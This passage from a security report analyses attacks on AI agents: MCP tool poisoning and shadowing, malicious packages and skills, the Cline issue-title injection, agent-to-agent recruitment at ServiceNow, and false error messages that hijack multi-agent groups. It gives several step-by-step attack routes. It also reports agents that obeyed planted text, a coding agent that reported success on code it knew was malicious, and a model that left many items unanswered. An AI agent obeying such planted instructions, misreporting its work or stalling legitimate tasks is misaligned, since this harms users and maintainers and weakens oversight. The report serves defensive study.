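5. A confirmation box shows a phone number and the word "Hi". The history comes after a long row of spaces, beyond the visible edge of the box. The user approves, and WhatsApp delivers her messages to the attacker.

After the switch, the agent did not have to call the attacker's tool for the attack to work. Running the attacker's server in a sealed environment would not have helped, because the server only had to supply text. WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection either, because the agent reads messages after WhatsApp has decrypted them.

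The user's approval at installation failed to protect her for two reasons. First, the attacker replaced the tool's description after she approved it. Second, she had approved a tool for fetching facts, not a change to how the agent used WhatsApp. The model reads all tool descriptions together, so one tool's description can change how the model uses another tool. Invariant calls this "shadowing". In an earlier test, the description of a tool for adding numbers made Cursor's agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

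Asking the user to confirm the message before it was sent was a better safeguard, because it concerned the harmful action itself. It failed because the confirmation box hid most of the message and showed a phone number without a name, which few people would recognise as wrong. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but by then the tool's description has already influenced the model.

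### Four threats that need different defences

The WhatsApp attack used a hostile tool description. An agent can also receive a hostile result from a legitimate tool, run a tool whose code is malicious, or depend on a tool that becomes malicious after an update. These threats may overlap in a single attack, because an update can introduce hostile text or malicious code.

In *Deadbugz*, Fogel (2026) describes a real campaign that used a hostile tool description. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, found an MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. After a client had made three tool calls, the server began returning different descriptions and prompts, which directed the agent to look for login keys and cloud passwords and to hide the search. A reviewer who tried the tool once or twice would have seen only harmless text. In 74 minutes on 10 August 2026, one GitHub account opened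 23 pull requests, most of them to add this server to other projects' settings. None had been merged when Fogel reviewed them, and he reports no victims. Attackers also use code repositories in other ways to reach coding agents and build systems.

A tool can return hostile instructions even when its server is not hostile. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant sent the user a message containing instructions, and the agent read it when it listed her recent chats. The agent then leaked her contacts. This was harder than attacking through a tool description, because the original wording failed and the researchers had to imitate the format of the tool's output so that the message seemed to have ended before their instructions began. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than descriptions, but they did not test this explanation.

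A legitimate tool can return hostile content, as a browser does when it loads a hostile web page. Business software can do the same. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. The attacker enters instructions in a public enquiry form, and Salesforce stores the text as a sales lead. When an employee asks Agentforce to process the lead, it follows the instructions, looks up confidential records and sends them out in the address of an image, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak. The article, which summarises a white paper by Noma Security, calls this a real incident but names no victim.

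An attacker who puts malicious code in a tool does not have to influence the model, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would still be exposed. For example, the agent correctly calls an email tool and the tool reports success, but the code does something else with the email.

### postmark-mcp: fifteen clean versions

Postmark delivers email for other businesses. In 2025, someone copied the code of its official MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its own server on npm and had no involvement with the package.

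The first 15 versions worked as advertised. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every email the tool sent. Neither the agent nor the visible recipients had any sign of this. Koi, a security company whose scanner detected the change, lists password resets, invoices and internal memos among the kinds of email exposed. Koi contacted the developer and got no reply, but the developer then deleted the package from npm. This did not remove copies that people had already installed.

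The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day from 300 organisations. It reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that about 20 per cent were in use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, calls the estimate a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, only slightly more than Koi's figure for one week. Downloads also include automated copies and repeated installations, so the true number of organisations could be much lower than 300.

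*From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) compares the abuse of third-party tools to a supply-chain problem, in which an attacker reaches many victims through a component they all use. The postmark-mcp package fits this description well. The same line of code would have worked in an ordinary email package, but a person writing an email by hand might have noticed the extra recipient, which an agent's user never sees.

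### Malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace

A skill is simpler to publish than an MCP server because it can consist entirely of written instructions. Users of OpenClaw, the agent program tested in LivePI, can install skills from the ClawHub marketplace. Unit 42 explains that OpenClaw does not isolate skills from the agent's permissions, so a malicious skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in sessions.

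In February 2026, The Hacker News reported that Koi had checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The attackers offered useful-sounding skills, such as a tracker for cryptocurrency wallets or a summariser for YouTube videos. The instructions listed a "prerequisite" to install, which was Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* adds that some skills spread keyloggers, which record what a person types, and backdoors.

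ClawHub's problem with malicious skills continued to grow. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco count of more than 800 malicious skills, about 20 per cent of the marketplace. The paper also cites a June 2026 case in which a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

These attacks use written instructions to persuade an agent or its user, but the harm usually comes from conventional malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most came from a few large campaigns and were familiar supply-chain abuse adapted to skills. A few exploited features of agents. One added itself to the commands that an agent program runs automatically, and others rewrote the agent's standing instructions.

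### Ox Security's figures

Ox Security, which sells security products, ran a much larger survey. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. The components came from npm, PyPI (the equivalent store for Python), MCP servers and agent skills. Several of the published percentages cover only the components that Ox's scanner flagged as suspicious.

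| Finding | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning in MCP servers | 22% | Flagged servers |
| Code that runs on installation or import, in MCP servers | 16% | Flagged servers |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning in skills | 26% | Flagged skills |
| Code that runs on installation or import, in skills | 0% | Flagged skills |
| Servers on infrastructure controlled by the publisher | 67% | Not stated: all servers or flagged ones |
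| Servers with an identifiable source owner | 70%, against 93% of npm packages | Not stated |
| Malicious in the first version Ox observed | 82% | Presumably malicious servers |

The 22 per cent figure is a share of the servers Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers. If Ox had flagged one server in 100, for example, poisoned servers would make up 0.22 per cent of the total. Without the number of flagged servers, readers cannot work out how common tool poisoning is.

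Ox concludes that hostile instructions are now a more common attack than malicious code in some of these ecosystems. For skills, the comparison partly reflects what Ox counted. Installing a skill usually means copying files, so installation would rarely run code. The ClawHavoc skills ran their malware later, when someone followed the instructions, and an analyst could reasonably count them as attacks by instruction, code or both.

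The 67 per cent figure matters because outsiders cannot inspect a program running on the publisher's own computers. The published source code may differ from what is running, and the publisher can change the program at any time. But Ox's figure may not hold for MCP servers in general. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire official MCP registry in August 2026 and found a remote address in 35.9 per cent of its 72,606 version records. The two measures differ, because Kraishan counted versions and a remote address need not belong to the publisher. Still, the gap shows that the result depends on which servers a study includes.

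### Academic counts

Kraishan's census covered 21,643 registered servers and scanned the source code of 14,353 for eight kinds of weakness. The scanner found a serious weakness in 11.1 per cent. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged only 56 per cent to be real. Correcting for these errors lowered the share to about 7.6 per cent. Most of these servers accepted network connections without checking who was connecting, which is usually carelessness and not an attack. The hand check covered every category except tool poisoning, so the corrected figure gives no reliable rate for it.

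*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers instead of reading their code. An automated audit in July 2026 reported tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers (11 per cent). These are scanner findings, not confirmed attacks. The sample is also small and unstable. The researchers had confirmed 464 servers as active, but 193 of them disappeared in one three-day period.

Many registered servers may never have worked. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 400 servers meant to run on the user's own machine. Only 48.8 per cent completed the opening exchange with a client, and 37.5 per cent failed to start. A hostile server has to work to do harm, so the percentage of all registry entries that are hostile may understate the risk among servers people can actually use.

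Researchers have better counts for skills, because several teams checked suspicious ones by hand or by observing their behaviour.

| Source | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 (about 0.27%) |

In the largest of these studies, *MalSkills* (2026), an automated system flagged 620 skills, and two researchers confirmed 400. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) attributes 54.1 per cent of the activity it observed to a single actor who impersonated known brands. A few prolific attackers can therefore make malicious skills very common on one marketplace while they remain rare elsewhere. The small percentages are also minimums, since none of the teams could inspect every skill by hand. *Exploring the Emerging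 Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub and notes that its researchers lacked time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

The number of skills flagged as suspicious can be far higher than the number confirmed as malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) found that ClawHub's own scanner marked 46.8 per cent of skills as suspicious, compared with 23 per cent on Skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory. Either the marketplaces contain far more malicious skills than anyone has confirmed, or most of the warnings are false. Hand-checked counts suggest that most are false, at least outside ClawHub.

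### What signing, pinning, registries and review can stop

A digital signature shows who published a component and that nobody has altered it since. This protects users when a stranger tampers with an honest publisher's package, but not when the publisher is dishonest. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the malicious one. Signing would have exposed the fraud only if the user's software had required Postmark's signature. Kraishan reports that signing is largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

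With version pinning, the user's software keeps using one version of a package. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the blind copies. Many users instead request the latest version, so the software may fetch new code every time the agent loads the server. Help Net Security notes that skills are less exposed because they are usually fixed files that people update by hand. However, pinning delays security fixes, and it has no effect on a remote server, where the publisher decides what runs.

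A client can also pin a tool's description. When the user approves the tool, the client computes a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and asks for approval again if the hash later changes. Invariant recommended this in April 2025, and Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* offers a free tool that requires manual approval of changes. The check would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It could have stopped the Deadbugz server only if it also covered prompts. It would not have caught postmark-mcp, where the code changed and the description could stay the same.

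Description pinning could also generate many warnings about harmless changes. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1 per cent had changed their advertised description, packages or address. Most of these changes are probably routine maintenance, and a user who has approved dozens of them may approve a hostile one by habit. In 370 cases (4.2 per cent), the server's address had moved to a different host while its registered name stayed the same. Such a move could mean a new hosting company or a new owner, and MCP does not notify users of the move.

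The official registry cannot be used to detect changes to tool descriptions because none of the 72,606 version records contains a description. Many marketplaces also do little to check submissions. Ox Security claims that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted its malicious test server without review, and that only GitHub's registry blocked it. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), Ox again found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers, some of which had addresses on expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains could answer requests meant for the original server, even if the publisher never releases an update.

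Reviewing submissions can stop a hostile description or malicious code that is present from the start. Ox's figure of 82 per cent suggests that it usually is, although the figure would also include servers that turned hostile before Ox began watching. However, *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three registries that claimed to have security mechanisms. Attackers can also delay the hostile behaviour, as in Deadbugz, until after review.

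False alarms are a further problem because malicious components are rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 190 malicious skills and 998 harmless ones, so only about one warning in six is correct. A marketplace needs people to check flagged skills before it removes them or shows users an alarming label.

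A marketplace can act quickly once someone has confirmed an attack. The platforms removed all 157 malicious skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* reported. Removal protects new users but leaves installed copies in place, as happened with postmark-mcp. Popularity is a poor guide for users choosing a server, since Kraishan found only a weak link between a server's GitHub stars and the absence of serious weaknesses.

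| Measure | Hostile description | Hostile result from an honest tool | Malicious code | Hostile update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | No, if the publisher is hostile | No | Only if the attacker lacks the signature the client requires | Same limit |
| Pinning the package version | No, if hostile at approval | No | No, if malicious at approval | Yes for installed packages; no for remote servers |
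| Pinning the description | Only if it changes after approval | No | No | Yes for changed descriptions; no for changed code |
| Review before listing | Yes, if the reviewer sees the hostile text | No | Yes, if the reviewer sees the code that will run | Only if reviewers check every version |
| Removal from a registry | New users only | No | New users only | New users only |

None of these measures stops a legitimate tool from returning a hostile result, because the tool, its publisher and its code are all genuine. A fully vetted WhatsApp server will still deliver a hostile message from a stranger. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. Protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do after it reads a hostile result.

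### The cases by the five questions

| Question | WhatsApp demonstration | postmark-mcp | ClawHavoc skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary, and what can they write to? | The operator of a second MCP server, who controls its tool descriptions | A developer using Postmark's name, who controls the package's code | Anyone who can publish a skill on ClawHub |
| How does the attack reach the agent? | A changed description enters the context | The user installs or updates the package | The user installs a skill and follows its false prerequisite |
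| What privileges does the agent or tool have? | Reading and sending the user's WhatsApp messages | Sending email for the user | Files, command line and logged-in sessions |
| What harm follows? | Exfiltration of message history | A copy of every email the tool sends | Theft of data by malware |
| Who could notice? | The user, by scrolling through the confirmation box | Anyone who checks the email logs for the extra recipient | The marketplace, or security software on the user's computer |
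| Exploited or demonstrated? | Demonstrated | Exploited; number of victims unknown | Exploited; number of victims unknown |

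## Coding agents and the software supply chain: the Cline incident

In February 2026, someone used the publishing credentials of the coding assistant Cline's maintainers to release an unauthorised version of it. The attacker probably obtained the credentials through an AI agent that the maintainers had set up to sort bug reports. Unlike the developer of postmark-mcp, the attacker did not have to imitate another company's product to find victims.

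### An agent that read strangers' bug reports

Cline is an open-source project on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public post that reports a fault or requests a feature. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers began using an agent based on Anthropic's Claude for the first reading of new issues. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that carries out a project's automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. Projects also use GitHub Actions to build and publish their software.

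Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a stranger could get from an issue to Cline's publishing credentials. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes the route:

1. The attacker opens an issue, which starts the agent. The maintainers had allowed any GitHub user to do this.
2. The workflow copies the issue's title into the agent's prompt. The title tells the agent to install a piece of software before it continues.
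3. The agent, which can run commands, installs the software. An installation script immediately runs the attacker's code, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
4. The code puts altered files in the project's cache, where workflows store files they expect to reuse.
5. Overnight, another workflow builds a test version of Cline. It loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code again.
6. This second workflow holds the credentials for publishing Cline, and the attacker's code copies them.

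The first workflow could read the repository and edit issues but could not change Cline's code. It was dangerous because it shared a cache with the second workflow. The credentials for test versions also worked for the versions that ordinary users install.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan's disclosure, the official advisory (OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, 2026) and Cline's account (Rizwan's *Post-mortem*, 2026) agree on the main dates. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Bargury adds an earlier event that he recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity.

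| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; three later attempts to reach Cline also fail | Khan |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with a planted instruction in its title | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Overnight builds fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token | Rizwan |
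| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that stolen credentials still work, and Khan informs Cline | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials | Khan |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm | OSV |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, and seven minutes later marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid | OSV |

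A token is a string of characters that works like a password for a program. Cline had checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token.

### What the release installed

Release 2.3.0 differed from the previous one only in its version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent program tested in LivePI. Cline's editor extensions were not part of the incident.

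The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the preceding 30 days, or about 4,650 every eight hours, so the count is close to the package's normal traffic. As with postmark-mcp, the download count does not show how many machines were affected. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

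Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a lasting foothold because it can run as a background service with wide access to the machine. Plate points out that the release neither installed nor started that service, and thinks the attack was more like a prank. The package record supports Plate, since the script only installed the program. Likhith also warns of a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script requested the latest version, which should have included the fix. The official advisory rates the severity as low. The harm was small only because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, and the same script could have installed software that steals passwords.

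### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan reproduced the first stage in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account. Claude Opus 4.5 installed his test package in every attempt. He worked out the later stages from Cline's workflow files and his experience using the same cache technique on other projects, and does not report carrying them out against Cline.

Someone used a working npm token for Cline on 17 February, but how they got it is less certain. The title of the issue opened on 28 January closely resembled the titles in Khan's tests, which had been visible in his public copy of the repository since 2 January. The failed overnight builds showed a sign typical of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published. Bargury attributes the whole attack, with high confidence, to the account that opened the issue.

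This evidence is circumstantial. It makes prompt injection the most likely first step but does not prove it. Nobody has published a log showing that Claude obeyed the title, or proof that the account's owner released version 2.3.0. Rizwan explains how the flaw could expose the token but does not identify who took it or when. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

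If Bargury is right that the attacker acted 12 days before Khan's publication, the publication did not cause the theft. Cline could have prevented the theft by acting on the private report, and could still have prevented the release by deleting the right token on 9 February. The attacker's motive is unknown, but Bargury suspects a bug bounty hunter, partly because the same account had tried a different attack on a New Relic test repository that invited such research.

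### Model faults and build-system faults

| Link in the chain | What allowed it | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger could start the agent | A setting that admitted every GitHub user | Workflow configuration |
| The agent followed an instruction in a title | The model did not separate data from commands | Model |
| The agent could install software | Command-line access that sorting issues did not require | Workflow configuration |
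| Code in one workflow could affect another | A shared cache | Build system |
| A test build could expose production releases | Credentials that worked for both | Credential management |
| The token still worked on 17 February | Deletion of the wrong token | Human error |

Only one link in the attack was a fault of the model, and choosing a more resistant model would not have been an obvious fix. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, yet it obeyed Khan's title every time. The title presented the installation as a routine step before the real work, much as the fake Python library offered a licence as the fix for an error. Installing packages is normal for a coding agent, and the harmful code was inside the package.

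Cline's setup was one example of a wider class of flaws. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes two patterns. In the first, a stranger's text reaches the agent's prompt and the agent misuses its tools, as at Cline. In the second, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script acts on that answer. The second pattern can cause harm even when the model has no tools, for example if a script publishes any contribution that the model labels safe.

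### Nx: malware that gave orders to the agent

In the Cline incident, text gave an attacker a way to run code. The order was reversed in the August 2025 compromise of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, where malicious code already running on developers' machines prompted the coding agents installed there to look for secrets.

An attacker in that position could search the disk with conventional code, but would have to specify in advance which files to look for. A coding agent can work from a general description and judge which files are likely to contain keys. Using the agent also reduces the amount of suspicious code in the malware, because a program that the developer trusts does part of the work in response to a written request.

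The developer's agent was hijacked without indirect prompt injection. A program running under the developer's account can start an agent and supply the request itself, so the request does not come from an untrusted web page or issue. Training a model to ignore instructions in the content it reads therefore does not help. The model would have to refuse the request as harmful in itself, but developers sometimes have good reasons to search for exposed keys. The program may also be able to choose the agent's settings, including whether the agent asks for approval.

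### Recent measurements

Coding scenarios had the lowest attack success rate in the Arena, but three later studies tested coding agents under conditions closer to the Cline incident.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) created temporary GitHub repositories and ran real workflows from four AI providers. They tried 11 attacks, five times each. Some used the text of an issue or pull request, and others used a configuration file, which tells a coding agent how to work on a project. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and the workflow may load it as the owner's instructions before the agent reviews the request. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

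| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Planted configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

One of the configuration-file attacks needed no commands or stolen keys. The researchers submitted a security module with a deliberate flaw, along with a file containing a note to the reviewing agent that another team checked such code. Claude, the reviewing agent, reported the flaw only when the file was absent.

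The zeros in the table are weak evidence of safety. The researchers calculate that an attack failing in all five trials could still have a true success rate of up to 43 per cent. Opus 4.5's behaviour in Khan's test also suggests that a differently worded issue might succeed.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, tested what happens when a developer uses an agent on a repository that already contains malicious code. They planted code in 20 real projects and ran OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4, 1,920 times. An attack succeeded if a planted secret reached a test server. The rate depended heavily on the task:

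- running the project's tests: 45.5 per cent
- installing and building the project: 24.9 per cent
- adding a feature: 14.8 per cent
- fixing a bug: 8.6 per cent

These rates do not measure how often agents obey planted text, because an agent asked to run tests will execute the test files. A person who ran them without reading them would suffer the same theft. In smaller comparisons with Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, attacks also succeeded most often when the task was running tests. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

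In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but agents can read. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half addressed an agent that the project's maintainers ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the workflow first. The search would have missed the Cline issue because its instruction was in the title, which GitHub displays.

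Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight of them at least in part, and the other four models carried out none. Small models are cheap enough to run on every new issue, so projects may choose the most vulnerable kind to sort them. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every attack but returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, which would have left those issues unsorted. The test allowed one response per attack, so it could not show whether a longer attack would have worked.

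### Why a low success rate can still matter

A coding agent usually has a command line and often has access to keys for other services. Rizwan writes that giving a model a command line in a workflow that reads public text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The damage from a stolen publishing key, like that from a stolen mailbox, has no fixed limit.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. Opening another issue takes almost no effort, although maintainers might notice a series of them. According to Bargury, the account that targeted Cline opened and closed several more test issues over the following days.

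One successful attack on a maintainers' agent can reach every user of the software. The attacker had to deceive only the Cline maintainers' agent, and people who downloaded version 2.3.0 did not need to use an agent unsafely to be affected. The exposed workflow also held the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which Cline said had been installed five million times, and many editors update extensions automatically. In an attack success rate, hijacking this agent counts the same as hijacking one person's shopping assistant.

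### Separations that would have broken the chain

The simplest separation is to prevent an agent that reads strangers' text from running commands. Khan recommends that an agent sorting issues only read files and make the few GitHub requests it needs. In GitInject, restricting tools reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to five, but one of five legitimate tasks then failed. Four of those five attacks influenced the agent's judgement, which does not require a command line. For this reason, Nakibly and Babo advise projects never to let a model's verdict alone open a security gate.

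Release workflows should not load files that less trusted workflows can change. Cline no longer uses caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, which makes builds slower. Khan also recommends publishing test versions under a separate name, with credentials that cannot publish the main product.

Short-lived credentials would have helped too. With trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from an approved workflow, which receives a temporary credential for that run. Cline had already enabled this, but Plate's reading of the package record suggests that Cline had not disabled its older, long-lived tokens. If it had disabled them, the stolen token would not have worked on 17 February. Code running inside the approved workflow might still misuse the temporary credential before it expires.

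GitInject also tested a one-line setting that stops a workflow from leaving its GitHub token in the downloaded repository. The setting blocked three of the nine attacks without affecting any legitimate task. Two attacks still succeeded when it was combined with restricting the agent's tools and removing instruction files from pull requests. Accepting work only from trusted authors blocked all nine, but an agent meant to answer the public cannot use that rule. Removing hidden text from issues would not have helped Cline, because the attack was in the visible issue title.

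Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. StepSecurity sells a tool for this with a default delay of two days, which is long enough to have avoided version 2.3.0, since that version was current for only eight hours. The company's scanner flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, partly because it lacked the usual proof of origin. A delay works only if somebody detects the attack in the meantime, and like version pinning, it also delays security fixes.

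### The two compromises by the five questions

| Question | Cline | Nx |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary, and what can they write to? | An unidentified person who could open GitHub issues and later publish on npm | An attacker whose malware was already on developers' machines |
| How does the attack reach the agent? | Probably through the title of an issue | The malware gives the agent a request directly |
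| What privileges does the agent have? | A command line and a cache shared with the release workflow | The developer's files and command line |
| What harm follows? | Unrequested software on users' machines; it could have been malware | A search for the developer's secrets |
| Who could notice? | Maintainers, from odd issues and failed builds; scanners that check a package's origin | The developer, from unexpected agent activity; security software |
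| Exploited or demonstrated? | The release was real; injection as the first step is likely but unproven | Exploited |

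## Instructions that pass between agents and persist in memory

In the Cline incident, a shared cache connected the agent that read strangers' text to the workflow that held the publishing credentials. When agents work in groups, a hijacked agent may not need a weakness like that cache, because it can ask a more powerful agent for help. Planted text can also outlast the session in which an agent read it if the agent saves it as a note. Researchers have combined both effects in text that copies itself from agent to agent.

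### ServiceNow: a summarising agent that recruited another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to track support requests, and its Now Assist product adds agents that read and update the records. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company AppOmni had found a way to turn these agents against the companies using them. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief of security research, tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read support tickets and summarised them, and the other could read, create and update records. The attack went as follows:

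1. Costello logged in as a user who could open tickets but could not read other people's.
2. He opened a ticket and planted instructions in its description. They told any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one before doing its own job, and to find other agents if it could not do this alone.
3. An administrator used the summarising agent on the ticket.
4. Now Assist looked for an agent that could do the copying and gave the work to the record-keeping agent.
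5. The confidential text appeared in Costello's own ticket, where he could read it.

Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the task. In this test, an administrator had started it, so Costello's low-privilege user could use the record-keeping agent as a confused deputy, making it act with the administrator's rights. In other tests, he got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

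The attack depended on three default settings, which gave an agent that only had to summarise tickets a way to change records. The underlying model supported agents finding one another ("agent discovery"), agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each agent became discoverable on publication. Costello thinks administrators often did not know this. ServiceNow told him that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it was "expected behavior" under the defaults, but considered the defaults dangerous.

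He recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring a person to approve any tool call that changes records or sends email. Separate teams would not prevent an agent from being hijacked, but there would be fewer other agents it could use. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring agents, demonstrated the flaw and reported no victims.

### Why agents trust one another's messages

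A message from another agent enters the context as text, as a web page does. The receiving agent usually has more reason to act on the message than on a web page, because its developer has told it to cooperate with other agents. An orchestrator, which divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, has to rely on their reports that a file is missing or a step has failed. If it ignored them, the group could not adapt when something went wrong.

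An attacker can disguise where an instruction came from by passing it through another agent. If one agent reads a hostile page and repeats part of it in a report, the next agent receives the attacker's words as the first agent's findings.

Checking the sender's identity does not solve the problem, because a hijacked agent still has valid credentials. *The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, points out that the A2A standard verifies which agent is making a request but not why, or whether the request fits that agent's role. A message may also pass through several agents, each of which can change it, and an attacker can split an instruction across several messages that each look harmless. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem with delegated work. If an attacker changes a task's description at one step, every later agent may faithfully carry out the altered task.

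### Hijacking a group through a false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured how often an attacker could exploit this trust. They tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source programs for running groups of agents. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for choosing which agent acts next, making five set-ups in all. The AutoGen groups had an orchestrator and separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

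In the simplest attack, a user asks what a file contains. The file holds malicious code and a false error message claiming that the file can only be read by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passes the message to the orchestrator, which treats it as real and asks the code-running agent to run the file. The code would open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the user's machine.

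In the main test, a web page directed the group to download a file and then open or run it. The researchers combined three error messages with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times. The published success rates for the five set-ups, averaged across models, range from 45 to 64 per cent. Most are lower than the simple means of the per-model rates in the same table, which range from about 49 to 77 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference, so the exact averages are uncertain, but the attack often worked by either calculation.

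Groups of agents running on GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when a user openly asked for it, and they refused 72 per cent of the time. But when the instruction came through the web page, they ran the code in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up.

Three older injection templates, used as a baseline, succeeded in at most 1 per cent of trials. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack is distinct from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents rather than a single agent's reasoning. On a broader definition, it is still indirect injection, because a third party planted the false error message for an agent to read. The failure of these three templates therefore does not show that groups of agents resist planted text in general.

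The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered. In AutoGen, the success rate fell to between 19 and 22 per cent when a single page held both the error message and the code. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Why one agent's refusal may not protect the group

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

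An orchestrator can respond to an agent's refusal as it would to a missing file or a broken link, by looking for another way to finish the job. A refusal protects the user only if it stops the whole task or if every agent that might try next is told the reason for it.

Testing the safety of each agent separately would miss this problem. In another run, the group finished reading a harmless file, explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it, though no one had asked it to open a hostile file.

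### Agents of Chaos: two weeks with email, chat and a command line

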